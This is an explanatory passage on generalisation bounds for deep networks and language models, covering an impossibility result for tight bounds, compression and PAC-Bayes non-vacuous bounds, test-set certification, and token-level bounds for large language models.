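For σ² = ‖w*‖² = 0.5 and τ/n = 0.01, the bound is 0.605, and the lowest possible risk is 0.5. If the leading constant were 2 instead of 1, the bound could never fall below 1, however much data there was.

The bound also covers solutions whose norm is not minimal, and it rises by 21% when the norm is 10% above the minimum. In this analysis, then, good generalisation comes from low norm, not from a special property of the smallest-norm solution. But the proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear model. If the theorem's constant is as large as the stated limit of 66, it needs at least about 21,000 examples even with only one dominant direction.

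### Why no bound is tight everywhere

The replies succeed by using more information about the problem. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) show in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* that some such information is necessary. In the overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned function can be close to the true risk for all algorithms and distributions. Margin and norm bounds depend only on these two things.

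Suppose there are a million possible images, 1,000 of them in the training set, and a network that can produce every two-class labelling of them. In the first case, the true labels follow a random function f, and the algorithm returns f. In the second case, the true labels follow a different random function, and the algorithm returns a random f that agrees with it on the training set. The training set and f have the same joint distribution in both cases, but the risk is 0 in the first and about 0.5 in the second. A bound computed from only the training set and f can't distinguish the two cases, so if it is valid in the second, it must be too large by about 0.5 in the first.

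Gastpar and colleagues prove that, even for bounds that may also depend on the algorithm, if an algorithm performs well on certain distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. A bound could still be tight on natural images or text, but one cannot expect the same bound to be tight for every dataset and training method.

### Bounds below 1

Several methods do give non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, usually by modifying the network. One of them is compression. Suppose a fixed decoder can reconstruct the network from b bits, using a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Giving each codeword a failure probability of δ/2^b and applying Hoeffding's inequality yields

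R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.5 when b is about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. For the term to fall to 0.1, the network must fit into 180 bytes. The network with three hidden layers from the random-label experiments needs about 7 megabytes at four bytes per weight.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) achieve the necessary compression by training in a low-dimensional random subspace of the weights, then rounding and encoding the result. On CIFAR-10, their upper bound on the error rate is 58%, or 17% if part of the training data is used to choose the prior. The bounds apply to networks trained this way. Zhang and Louis find that both parts of this type of bound, the training error and the complexity term, fail their fragility tests.

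PAC-Bayes bounds can also become non-vacuous if the noise added to the weights is fitted to the network. Neyshabur and colleagues chose noise that is harmless for every possible input. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) instead measured how the noise affected predictions on the training data and optimised it to make the bound small. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained bounds between 16% and 22% for networks with test errors of about 3%. With random labels, the bound was above 1, as it should be. The guarantee covers a network that draws new noise for its weights at each prediction, not the original network.

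A PAC-Bayes bound can become looser when it is adapted to a network without noise. Ledent and colleagues point to a bound for noisy two-layer networks that uses Frobenius norms without a factor of the width and is non-vacuous in various cases. The versions for networks without noise include a factor of the width. The bound covers only two activation functions, GELU and the error function.

A test set is a much simpler way to certify a network's performance, if that is the only aim. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, whatever the architecture and training method. Complexity bounds have the advantage that they need no held-out data and might explain why a network generalises.

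In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treat each document as one example. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so they mix the model's predictions with a small share α of the uniform distribution, which keeps the loss per token at or below ln(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens. By combining low-rank weight updates with a random subspace, they obtain non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters, but these heavily compressed models generate poor text.

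A follow-up by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, uses a martingale argument to treat tokens rather than documents as data points. Because there are many more tokens than documents, the bounds require less compression and remain non-vacuous for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which writes fluent text. However, like other martingale bounds, they do not limit the loss on new documents.
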